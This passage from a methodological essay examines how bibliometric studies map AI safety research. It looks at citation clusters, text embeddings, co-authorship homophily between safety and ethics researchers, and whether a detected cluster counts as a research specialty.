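3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. Those they dropped included clusters on spelling correction and electronic health records.
4. They read titles and abstracts from a random sample of each cluster's papers and dropped clusters in which less than 40% seemed relevant. This left eight.

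| Category | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | adversarial examples, corrupted training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | explaining models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
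| Reward learning | robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | people teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two reward-learning clusters have two estimates each because the main text and an appendix give different figures. Toner and Acharya chose sample sizes to give a margin of about ±10 percentage points, so the gap between 81% and 56% is too large to be a rounding difference. Both figures are above the 40% cut-off, so the choice of clusters doesn't depend on which is right. With either set of estimates, roughly 12,500 of the 15,197 papers are relevant.

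Toner and Acharya found robustness the clearest and most cohesive category. All three of its clusters contain work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with stickers that cause a system to read it as a speed limit sign. When the estimates are weighted by cluster size, about 92% of the papers in these clusters are relevant, compared with 84% for interpretability and 63% to 72% for reward learning.

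Interpretability papers were harder to separate from other research. All five clusters that Toner and Acharya dropped in the last step came from this category. One mixed interpretability with research on negotiation and English classes, and they could not identify a theme. They estimated that the five clusters contained about 530 relevant papers, which are not in the final count.

The work on reward learning was mostly robotics. Its most cited paper was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, and much of the research aimed to make robots respond better to individual users. Toner and Acharya knew that some researchers in the area wanted to prevent AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals, but they thought reward learning fit the idea of AI safety less well than the other two categories.

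They also found a ninth cluster, which they described separately. It had 1,268 papers on the future of AI, and they judged 41% relevant. Its four most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. This cluster dealt most directly with AI safety by name, but a rule meant to keep out irrelevant work excluded it from the main list because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers.

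### What the clusters say about unity

The map has three categories because Toner and Acharya looked for three. Someone who started with fairness, privacy and machine ethics would have found different clusters and might have called those AI safety, so the result can't show that the field has three parts or that its parts belong together.

The map can't show that the field is fragmented either. Its nearly 2,000 AI clusters held over 1.9 million papers, or about 950 each. At this resolution, even a unified field of 15,000 papers would be split across about 16 clusters of average size.

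A better test would compare the number of references between the eight clusters with the number expected if each cluster's references were spread at random across AI research. If interpretability papers cited robustness papers much more often than expected, the two areas would have a real connection. Toner and Acharya don't report such a comparison.

The position of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is more informative, because nobody chose it in advance. Amodei and colleagues wrote the paper for AI researchers, but its citation links placed it with books about superintelligence and the singularity instead of with work on adversarial examples. This suggests that many robustness researchers were not building on the literature explicitly about AI safety. But the map assigns each paper to a single cluster, so robustness researchers might have cited "Concrete Problems" hundreds of times without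 changing its cluster.

All of this describes the map as it stood in 2021. A major update replaced these clusters before the report came out in February 2022. Toner and Acharya listed the closest match in the new map for each old cluster, but the memberships differed.

### AI safety on the current map

ETO's *Map of Science*, last updated on 15 October 2026, has over 91,000 clusters. It now groups articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that clusters based on citations alone had sometimes combined articles on very different themes. The change probably makes the clusters more coherent in subject but weaker evidence of a research community, since similar wording alone can now link two papers.

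AI safety is a filter on this map, not a region of its own. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the map, the filter returns every cluster in which the classifier labels at least 10% of the past five years' articles as AI safety. A cluster on medical imaging would qualify if one in ten of those articles dealt with bias or unreliable predictions. The clusters the filter returns may therefore belong to other specialties, with safety work making up only a small part.

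On an earlier version of the map, the prominent safety clusters covered corrupted training data, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. A newer cluster, "Security and Safety of Language Models", looks closer to what many people now mean by AI safety. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* lists it among the 50 fastest-growing clusters on the whole map. It is a plausible research front, but its title joins two subjects, and security researchers may account for more of its growth than people who would say they work on AI safety.

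The threshold matters as much as the definition. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a related search by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco for research on "trustworthy AI". They kept clusters in which at least 25% of articles matched their keywords, which left 18 clusters with 29,858 articles from the previous five years. ETO noted that its own classifier had found a similar number of AI safety articles, about 30,000. The similarity is a coincidence, because the two methods count articles differently. The 18 clusters could include many articles that don't match the keywords, and the classifier finds articles scattered across clusters that would never reach 25%.

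### What the indexes leave out

Even a perfect definition can find only what a database contains. Different kinds of missing work distort the picture in different ways.

For AI safety, the largest gap in the six corpora is forum posts. None includes them, although many MATS alumni publish on LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) excluded blog posts because the posts usually lack useful metadata. Leaving out forum posts makes the field look more focused on current systems than it is. It can also make ideas look newer than they are, because they enter the corpora only when someone turns a post into a paper.

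Forum posts missing from a database can also break up citation clusters. If two papers share only one reference, a forum post that the database doesn't contain, bibliographic coupling finds no link between them. A group that shares its main ideas through a forum could therefore look like several unrelated groups on a citation map.

Publication counts also miss work that companies publish only on their own websites. The ten companies with the most AI safety articles in ETO's newest data include Robert Bosch, with 93, and Baidu, with 76, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The broad definition favours large engineering firms, but that can't fully explain the two companies' absence. The conference count, which uses a narrow definition, found OpenAI authors on 74 safety papers and Anthropic authors on 51, so each must have a good deal of work in the literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected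 papers from organisations' websites partly to capture research published only there.

A search that leaves out preprints mainly finds AI safety papers later, because they often appear on arXiv first. It also misses work that never reaches a journal or conference. ETO includes arXiv, but the 2025 review included only a few preprints, and the conference count covered only papers that the three conferences had accepted. That count found nine papers on control (limiting the harm an uncooperative AI system could do) and five on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it). These low numbers may reflect where such researchers publish more than how many there are.

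ETO's *Documentation* lists two further gaps in its counts. The counts cover only articles with an English title or abstract, which understates China's contribution, and they exclude research that organisations keep private. In 2020, Juric and colleagues noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, had decided not to publish most of its work.

Filling the gaps also creates a bias. In the 2026 corpus, 78% of the papers come from chosen organisations and researchers, many of whom already know and cite each other. A citation or co-authorship network built from such a list will tend to look like a community, because community membership helped decide which papers were included. Using ETO's classifier instead will tend to make the corpus look scattered, because it includes thousands of people who may never have thought of their work as AI safety.

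## AI safety in text and in co-authorship

The six corpora leave out forum posts, which make up most of an older map of the field. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) maps 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues used "AI alignment research" as a name for the whole field, including governance. Their map shows the field as of March 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

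### Five clusters of posts and preprints

Kirchner and colleagues turned the title and abstract of each article into 768 numbers with SPECTER, a language model trained on citations between scientific papers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then grouped the articles with k-means, which requires choosing the number of clusters in advance.

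To choose that number, they looked at how far the articles lay from the centres of their clusters. The total distance falls with every extra cluster, so analysts can't just pick the number with the lowest total. They plot the total against the number of clusters and look for a bend in the curve, after which extra clusters reduce the total only slightly. For the seven papers in the earlier k-means example (at positions 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 50), the sum of squared distances is 1,747 with one cluster, 126 with two, 4 with three and 2.5 with four, so the bend is at three. Curves for real texts seldom bend so sharply, and Kirchner and colleagues concede that their choice of five was partly subjective.

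| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | systems that act in an environment | 567 | S. Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | S. Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20) |
| AI governance | politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21) |
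| Value alignment | learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | S. Armstrong (54) |

(The clusters add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources contain, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Different people dominated different clusters, although SPECTER had no information about authors. This is some evidence that the clusters correspond to real groups of researchers. But the groups overlapped. Stuart Armstrong, for example, was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters.

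The clusters also partly match where people published. Work on foundations, values and governance appeared mostly on the forum, and work on agents and tools mostly on arXiv. Forum posts open in a different style from abstracts, and this may explain some of the separation. Kirchner and colleagues warn that articles in the same cluster may not share a method or a research agenda.

### A fall that never happened

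In Kirchner and colleagues' first count, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected that the drop came from how they had collected the data. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand, so they had probably missed many recent ones.

To find the missing papers, they trained a simple classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that the alignment papers cited. Its AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.75, which means it scores a random alignment paper above a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was hard because papers that alignment researchers cite often cover closely related subjects. The classifier reliably rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers.

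Kirchner and colleagues then ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the number of arXiv papers rose as fast as the number of forum posts, so the earlier drop had been a collection error.

The new curve is weaker evidence of how fast the field grew. The added papers outnumber the original list by more than six to one, and Kirchner and colleagues don't report how many of them belonged to the field. AI research was also growing, so a classifier that wrongly accepted a fixed share of it would also have produced a rising curve.

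### Safety and ethics in words

Since then, much of the argument about where AI safety ends has concerned AI ethics. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some researchers who worked on the harms of existing AI replied that the letter overemphasized speculative risks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who recount the dispute, call AI ethics and AI safety "two overlapping communities".

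Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the overlap in text between their 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings, from 2018 on, of the conferences FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

Words about racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and recourse (a person's means of challenging a decision) occur almost only in the ethics papers, while words about catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks, unfamiliar inputs and methods for studying the inside of neural networks occur almost only in the safety papers. Some of this contrast comes from the choice of sources, because papers from two conferences on the social effects of AI would differ in vocabulary from papers by machine learning laboratories even if the researchers held the same views.

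To compare subjects more closely, one of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Seven risks stood out as common to both fields: models that nobody can interpret, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, changes in the data a system receives, and malicious use. Nobody repeated the coding, so it is unclear how much a second reader would have agreed.

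AI ethics and AI safety researchers can study the same subject with different aims and methods. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers that did this.

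### Are the two literatures converging?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also embedded every title and abstract, and found that the average similarity between each year's safety and ethics papers rose over time. To find out which field was moving, they compared each year's safety papers with the average of all ethics papers from the whole period, and each year's ethics papers with the average of all safety papers. Because these averages are fixed, any change must come from that year's papers. They found that safety papers were moving towards ethics, rather than the reverse.

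They also caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Other research supports this concern. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compared arXiv abstracts with GPT-revised versions and found that revision made the writing styles of different groups of researchers converge. *More of the same?* (2026) ran eight searches in CORE, a large collection of research papers, and in all eight found more similarity between papers in 2025 than the average for 2015 to 2020. It presents AI-assisted writing as a plausible cause but doesn't claim to have proved it.

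The convergence therefore needs a baseline. If safety papers have also become more similar to papers on databases, the rise in similarity is weak evidence of a convergence specific to ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't make such a comparison. However, more uniform prose would probably affect both fields, so it explains the rise better than the direction of the convergence.

A change in sources might explain the direction. The 383 papers from their earlier review, many of them on noisy data and outliers, go up only to November 2023. All the later safety papers come from the websites of selected organisations and researchers. If the later papers deal more with language models and the people who use them, the average safety paper would move towards ethics even if no researcher had changed subject.

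In research on language technology, the term "alignment" covers work in both AI ethics and AI safety. Dönmez and Falenska selected 281 papers that treat alignment as partly a social question and sorted them into ten clusters. The largest, with 45 papers, concerns bias and stereotypes. Others include learning from human feedback (39), jailbreaks and harmful behaviour (32) and theories of human values (28). The set leans towards ethics because the search terms included "moral" and "value" and the final selection excluded purely technical papers.

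Dönmez and Falenska's annotators also recorded what behaviour the research in each paper was meant to produce in an AI system, and their most common label was "underspecified". Two papers that both mention alignment may therefore have little else in common.

### Rebuilding the 83.1%

Co-authorship data can show whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together, which text can't. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that the two fields are deeply divided. The version published in July 2026 has the same figures.

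Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either field. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers in the set. For the network of authors, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

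Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%, the share of links that join two authors on the same side. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because each link between the two sides counts once in the total but lowers both sides' percentages.

Roytburg and Miller don't give the number of links of each kind, but their percentages imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Safety researchers therefore hold about 55.3% of all link ends and ethics researchers 44.7%. If links formed at random, about 51% (0.553² + 0.447²) would join people on the same side. The observed 83% is far above this baseline, which is also calculated from the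 published percentages, and Roytburg and Miller found it significantly higher than in both of their null models.

### Why the figure is too high

The labels and the links come from the same papers, which raises measured homophily. Suppose every author has three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and takes the label of the majority. If two co-authors share one paper, each has a 75% chance of getting that paper's label, because only one of their other two papers has to match it. They have the same label 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, even though nobody prefers co-authors with their own label.

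Neither null model corrects for this, because shuffling authors' labels and rewiring their links both break the connection between a joint paper and the labels its authors get from it. A fairer test would keep the author lists, shuffle the papers' labels and then relabel the authors.

The 2,328 mixed authors, 51% of the 4,564, raise another problem. Under Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The 17 crossing links must therefore involve mixed authors, and the percentages fit together only if Roytburg and Miller counted each of these authors as either safety or ethics. They don't explain how they assigned them. They also describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who focus exclusively on one field, which doesn't fit their definitions.

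The number of mixed authors is large partly because of how the labels work, since someone with more papers has more chances to use a word from the other list. Only 9% of authors with a single paper, whom the network leaves out, are mixed. An author with two papers drawn at random from the whole set would be mixed 59% of the time. The actual share in the network is lower, at 51%, even though many of these authors have more than two papers. Authors therefore do tend to keep to one side, although about half of those in the network have used both vocabularies.

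Some keywords also don't identify a field reliably. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "copyright". A paper on explaining loan decisions could count as pure safety, and a paper on fairness that mentions validation could count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller tested the lists on 225 papers whose subjects they knew. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers and agreed closely with two human readers. It also named the field of each paper it kept, but Roytburg and Miller based the labels on keywords instead. Random labelling errors would normally hide a divide, but everyone on a mislabelled paper gets the same wrong label, so some errors add to the measured homophily.

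Leaving out authors with only one paper removed 16,126 people, or 78% of the total. This was reasonable, because co-authors who had written nothing else would all share their paper's label, which would automatically raise homophily. However, it also removed most newcomers, who may be more or less divided than regular authors.

The choice of conferences matters too. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. The only specialised conference on the safety side, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, forum posts and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

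### Better evidence from the network of papers

Roytburg and Miller built a second network that links two papers if they share an author. In this network, 71.2% of links join papers on the same side. The figure expected by chance, calculated as before, is about 52%.

This lower figure is better evidence of a divide than the 83.1%. Each paper's label comes from its own words, so two papers by the same author can have different labels. The figure shows that people who publish repeatedly tend to stay with either safety or ethics. Prolific authors dominate the result, because someone with 20 papers creates 190 links, while someone with two creates only one.

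The figure lacks a comparison with other neighbouring subjects. Most researchers stay close to their earlier work, so papers on adversarial examples and papers on reward learning, both of which Toner and Acharya counted as AI safety, might be divided as sharply as safety and ethics are.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the papers look more integrated than the authors because a few people publish on both sides. They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because only the co-authorship network is affected by shared labels.

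### Do a few people hold the two sides together?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a small number of well-connected authors. They calculated how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers ran through the authors with the most links.

| Share of cross-group paths through | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
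| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% of authors carry 58.0% of the paths, but they would carry 52.9% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people have very many co-authors and would connect almost any two groups. The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers. The table behind this claim gives 88.1% for the top 5% of authors, not papers, and random labels give 86.4%.

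Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% of authors falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. The share also falls to zero in both null models. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so the removal probably deleted the authors whose share they were measuring. They write that connectivity declines much faster than in the null models, but in their table the top 5% lose less of their share in the real network than in either null model.

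### Distances between researchers

Roytburg and Miller's last test counts the pairs of authors who are linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are linked, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The preprint's appendix, which the published version omits, adds the figures for pairs of two safety or two ethics researchers.

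| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Ethics and safety researchers are most clearly separated at three steps, where 1.8% of mixed pairs (one researcher from each side) are connected, compared with an average of 3.2% for same-side pairs. At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the same-side average is no longer significant.

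The baseline of 21.5% also looks too high. Shuffling labels within a fixed set of authors should give the average over all pairs in that set. That average would be about 18.5% if safety and ethics researchers were in the proportions that Roytburg and Miller report for pure authors (1,233 to 1,003). The shuffle may have given labels to mixed authors as well as pure ones, and mixed authors probably have more papers and therefore more co-authors. If so, about two thirds of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% does not come from a divide between the fields.

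Together, the tests suggest a real but moderate separation. The strongest evidence is the homophily among papers and the shortage of short paths, while the results on bridges add very little.

### A canon of 200 papers

Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in the social sciences drew the field's boundary differently and found a much more connected field. To map what practitioners regard as the canon of AI safety, they chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark papers and following social media, forums and the publication lists of prominent researchers. They checked their selection against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook.

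The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and over 95% of these authors belong to a single component of the co-authorship network. Academics and company researchers form distinct clusters within it. People who had several affiliations across their papers make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of the quarter of authors with the highest betweenness. Most of them had moved between sectors mid-career.

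A second network, whose nodes are institutions, has an assortativity of 0.087. This seems to measure how much universities, companies and non-profits collaborate with their own type. A value of 1 would mean they always do, and 0 would mean they do so no more than expected by chance. If chance alone would put 40% of links between institutions of the same type, a value of 0.087 means about 45%. The authors in Roytburg and Miller's study would score about 0.66 on the same scale. The two results are compatible because the institutional score concerns types of employer, while Roytburg and Miller's result concerns subjects.

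Thieser and the co-author conclude that AI safety resembles a trading zone more than a unified field. They use this term from the history of science to mean that institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while each keeps its autonomy. The career moves fit this reading, but the assortativity fits an integrated field equally well. Assortativity also does not capture isolation, because a paper whose authors all work for one company creates no link between institutions. They also note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than elite universities.

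### Why the canon forms one component

Long author lists make a single component likely. Suppose each author of a paper has a 5% chance of appearing on another paper in the set. The chance that the paper is connected to the rest is then 14% with three authors, 37% with nine, and 92% with 50. Connecting a 50-author paper also adds all 50 people to the component.

Very few shared authors are enough to connect the papers in a co-authorship network. Connecting 200 papers takes 199 repeat appearances by authors, which ten people with about 21 papers each could supply. The other 1,805 authors could each have written a single paper and never have met anyone from another team.

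Thieser and a co-author weighted the co-authorship links so that papers with many authors wouldn't dominate. They credit the weighting to Newman, but they divide by the square root of n − 1, where n is the number of authors on a paper, while Newman divided by n − 1. Each link from a paper with 101 authors therefore gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Neither weighting affects the network's connected components.

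Picking the papers by hand also biases the co-authorship network towards connection. Searching the publication lists of prominent researchers adds papers that already share an author. Reading lists are biased towards well-known people, who tend to have many collaborators, while an obscure paper by an isolated team is unlikely to be included. To see how much the selection matters, an analyst could take 200 prominent papers from another field with equally long author lists and check how many authors fall into one component.

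Readers of the online post raised several of these problems:

- One thought 200 papers far too few. The reader estimated that adding papers from fellowships and similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students agreed to check their coverage.
- The same reader suggested that universities might look central partly because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students added that fellows might also list their graduate programme as their affiliation, and said they would look for a way to show such connections.
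- Another recommended comparing the results with a larger, less selective set. The students plan to do so eventually, but worried that keywords would distort a field with such varied participants.
- A third suggested adding citations. Thieser replied that they had considered it, but that it was hard to weight citations by age in such a fast-moving field, and that a citation's meaning is more ambiguous than joint authorship.

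Thieser also accepted that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and said they wanted a comparison case, without which nobody can tell whether 95% is high. Candidates included AI capabilities research and blockchain mechanism design, which also has strong ties to industry.

### Similar texts, separate teams

Safety and ethics papers can become more similar while their authors continue to work in separate teams. In the invented table on animal hearing, for example, papers 1 and 2 are both about bats but share no authors or institute.

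Methods can also spread without collaboration, because researchers can learn a technique from a published paper without meeting the people who developed it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found autoencoders, a tool for picking out patterns in what a neural network has learned, in both the safety and ethics literatures. Safety researchers use them to look for concepts that people can understand, and ethics researchers use them to study bias. Both fields have also begun to study jailbreaks, perhaps just because both now study language models.

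Roytburg and Miller infer that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they point to separate conferences, departments and sources of funding. That is plausible, but their network analysis doesn't test this. Researchers may also avoid collaborating because they disagree about which harms matter most, even when they use the same terms.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare one year with the next, while Roytburg and Miller combine six years in one network. The combined figure would partly hide any large increase in joint work in 2024 and 2025. Calculating homophily separately for each year would show whether the researchers are converging as well.

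References would help to explain the convergence in text. If ethics and safety papers on jailbreaks increasingly cite each other, the two groups are building on each other's work, but if each group cites only its own papers, they are working on the same problem separately. None of these studies counts the references between the two fields.

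## When does a detected group count as a specialty?

Even a clear divide in a network, such as the one between AI safety and AI ethics authors, doesn't make the group on either side a specialty. Getting from a cluster to a specialty takes an argument with four premises:

1. Publications record the communication that matters.
2. Members of a specialty cite, write with or write like one another more than they do outsiders.
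3. The algorithm recovers groups that do this.
4. A recovered group that lasts is a specialty.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, every specialty will appear as a cluster, so the lack of a cluster is evidence that there is no specialty. But clusters can also arise in other ways. Inferring a specialty from a cluster requires premise 4, for which Garfield's evidence in *Mapping the Structure of Science* was less conclusive.

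Doubts also compound. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

### Communication outside the record

Premise 1 is doubtful because many ties are informal, as in Kuhn's phage group. *Taking the Measure of Science* (1981), a review of theories about why scientists cite, mentions a controversy in opiate receptor research over colleagues who had received too few citations. Some researchers tried to repair the damage with private letters acknowledging the achievement. An analyst with only the citation index would see the neglect but not the letters. The review also discusses the sociologist Norman Kaplan's 1965 point that scientists have many intellectual influences but write short reference lists.

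Publications are a late as well as an incomplete record of a specialty. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985) quotes the sociologist David Edge's warning that a specialty may have done its best work before anyone studies it.

AI safety researchers know their own record has such gaps. *Methodology* describes the procedure for a 2025 review of technical AI safety, which relied mainly on papers and blog posts and mostly left out privately circulated Google documents and Discord chats.

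However, a record that omits the conversations can still be useful if it varies with them. *Taking the Measure of Science* also covers Nigel Gilbert's 1977 theory that authors cite mainly to persuade. They choose references that their intended readers already respect, so a reference list is evidence of whom an author is writing for. In Gilbert's view, co-citation clustering works because it pools many authors' perceptions of how their field is organised. An analyst can use it to learn which groups scientists believe exist, but not who talks to whom.

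Nicholas Mullins and three colleagues compared the two directly in 1977, and *Taking the Measure of Science* summarises their result as an association between citation networks and social networks. Mullins's work of 1977 and 1980 covered research on Australia antigen, a marker of hepatitis, and on L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, according to *The cognitive structure of cocitation clusters associated with scientific specialties* (1986). Both subjects had their own clusters on Small and Griffith's map. The association supports using citations as indirect evidence of communication. But two biomedical subjects are a small sample, and an association between networks doesn't mean that every cluster is a group.

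### When software chooses the words and references

Gilbert's explanation assumes that authors choose their own references. If an AI system suggests them, the reference list partly reflects which papers the system associates with the subject. Authors who have never heard of each other may then cite the same pair of papers because they used the same system.

A few accepted citation suggestions could join two clusters. Suppose that, of 1,000 papers, 40 cite document A and 30 cite document B, but none cites both. An AI system then suggests citing both in 200 of the other papers, and one in ten of those papers ends up citing both. Now 60 papers cite A, 50 cite B and 20 cite both, which gives a cosine of 20/√(60 × 50) = 0.37. Single-link clustering with a threshold of 0.3 would merge the clusters containing A and B, although only 2% of the papers cite both. None of the mapping studies of AI safety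 separates references that authors found on their own from ones that software suggested.

AI-written prose weakens the evidence from text in a similar way, because it can make the writing of different groups more alike. Co-authorship data is less affected, since two people can use the same writing tool without working together. An analyst can therefore check whether a group found in recent text or references also appears in co-authorship data, or in papers from before these tools were widely used.

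### A community without a cluster

The publications of a specialty's members may also be linked no more closely to each other than to outside work. *Delineation of Scientific Fields* describes some areas of science as dense and segregated, and others as so internally varied and so closely connected to neighboring areas that their boundaries are unclear.

Chubin gives the example of people in the 1980s who studied interdisciplinary research. They had held three international conferences, formed an association and claimed a journal, *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*, so they had all the outward social signs of a specialty. But they came from many disciplines, and Chubin expected their papers to remain scattered across those disciplines.

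A clustering algorithm can miss such a group. Suppose 100 researchers with a common interest are spread evenly over ten literatures of 1,000 papers each. Each writes one paper with 30 references, two to other members of the group and 28 to the author's local literature. If the references were spread at random over all 10,000 papers, each member would cite an average of 0.3 papers by other members. Members therefore cite each other nearly seven times as often as expected by chance, but the algorithm will probably put each paper with its local literature because most of its references are there.

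The members do cite one another preferentially, so premise 2 holds and the fault is in the clustering. An analyst with a list of members, perhaps from a conference programme, could easily find the pattern by counting the references between them.

Chubin's example is imperfect because the group had no graduate curriculum and its specialists had moved from other subjects. Under the definition used here, a group that doesn't train successors is not a specialty, even if it holds many conferences.

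A specialty can also lose some of its citation links because its members agree. Once everyone in a field knows a discovery, authors may stop citing the papers that reported it. *Taking the Measure of Science* gives the discovery papers of plate tectonics as an example. When citations to a specialty's core papers decline, the specialty may therefore have absorbed its founding results rather than broken up.

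### A cluster without a community

The methods papers that held Small and Griffith's biomedical cluster together show the opposite problem. Their authors did not share a research problem, but anyone who judged the papers by order and durability might have taken them for a specialty. Small and Griffith plotted 28 of the 29 papers by co-citation, and the papers formed a sensible progression from electron microscopy to techniques for separating very small molecules. They left out Lowry's paper on measuring proteins, which was co-cited so heavily with the others that it would have pulled them into a single point.

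Lowry's paper also shows that a group can last a long time without being a specialty. The paper appeared in 1951, and scientists cited it more than 10,000 times in 1979. Its count had risen in every annual edition of the Science Citation Index. *Taking the Measure of Science* calls such citations "knee-jerk references", which authors make out of habit. Some methods have their own specialty, made up of people who improve the technique and teach it, but those people would be a small minority of those who cite a paper like Lowry's.

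A shared tool can connect distant subjects on a map of research. Small and Griffith's map linked plate tectonics indirectly to biomedicine because researchers in both areas used the same statistical methods for sorting objects by similarity. Autoencoders could similarly link safety and ethics on a map of AI research, since researchers in both areas use them.

The premise that a lasting cluster is a specialty therefore needs a stricter definition of "lasting". A group of people must keep working on connected problems and bringing in new members, though the documents they cite may change completely.

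### The collagen researchers

The documents in a specialty's co-citation cluster can change completely within two years. *Mapping the Structure of Science* describes the clusters Small built for each year from 1970 to 1974, including one on collagen, the main protein in connective tissue. In 1971, all the documents in the collagen cluster were about the molecule's structure. By 1973, none of them remained, and the cluster was about how the body makes collagen. Someone who matched clusters by their documents would have concluded that one specialty had ended and another had begun.

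At the end of 1974, Small surveyed 24 researchers whose 1973 papers had cited at least one document in that year's cluster. He told them nothing about the citation analysis. Eleven answered in full, and their answers described one field that had changed direction:

- All 11 named the discovery of procollagen, the molecule from which the body makes collagen, as an important advance.
- Ten agreed that the field had gone through a major change, and nine of them credited procollagen.
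- All 11 named the same person, Bornstein, as a leading investigator.
- At least two people named each of nine papers as the first to report an advance, and eight of the nine had appeared in a cluster.

The ninth paper concerned inherited defects in how the body processes collagen, which five of the 11 considered an important advance. It had enough citations in 1973 but too few co-citations, then fell below the citation threshold in 1974. Research on genetically different types of collagen had formed a separate cluster as early as 1972, but at first no one had thought to look for more than one collagen cluster.

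Null models and repeated runs can help rule out accidental clusters, but they can't show that two stable clusters belong to one specialty. Someone has to ask the researchers or know the subject well to determine that.

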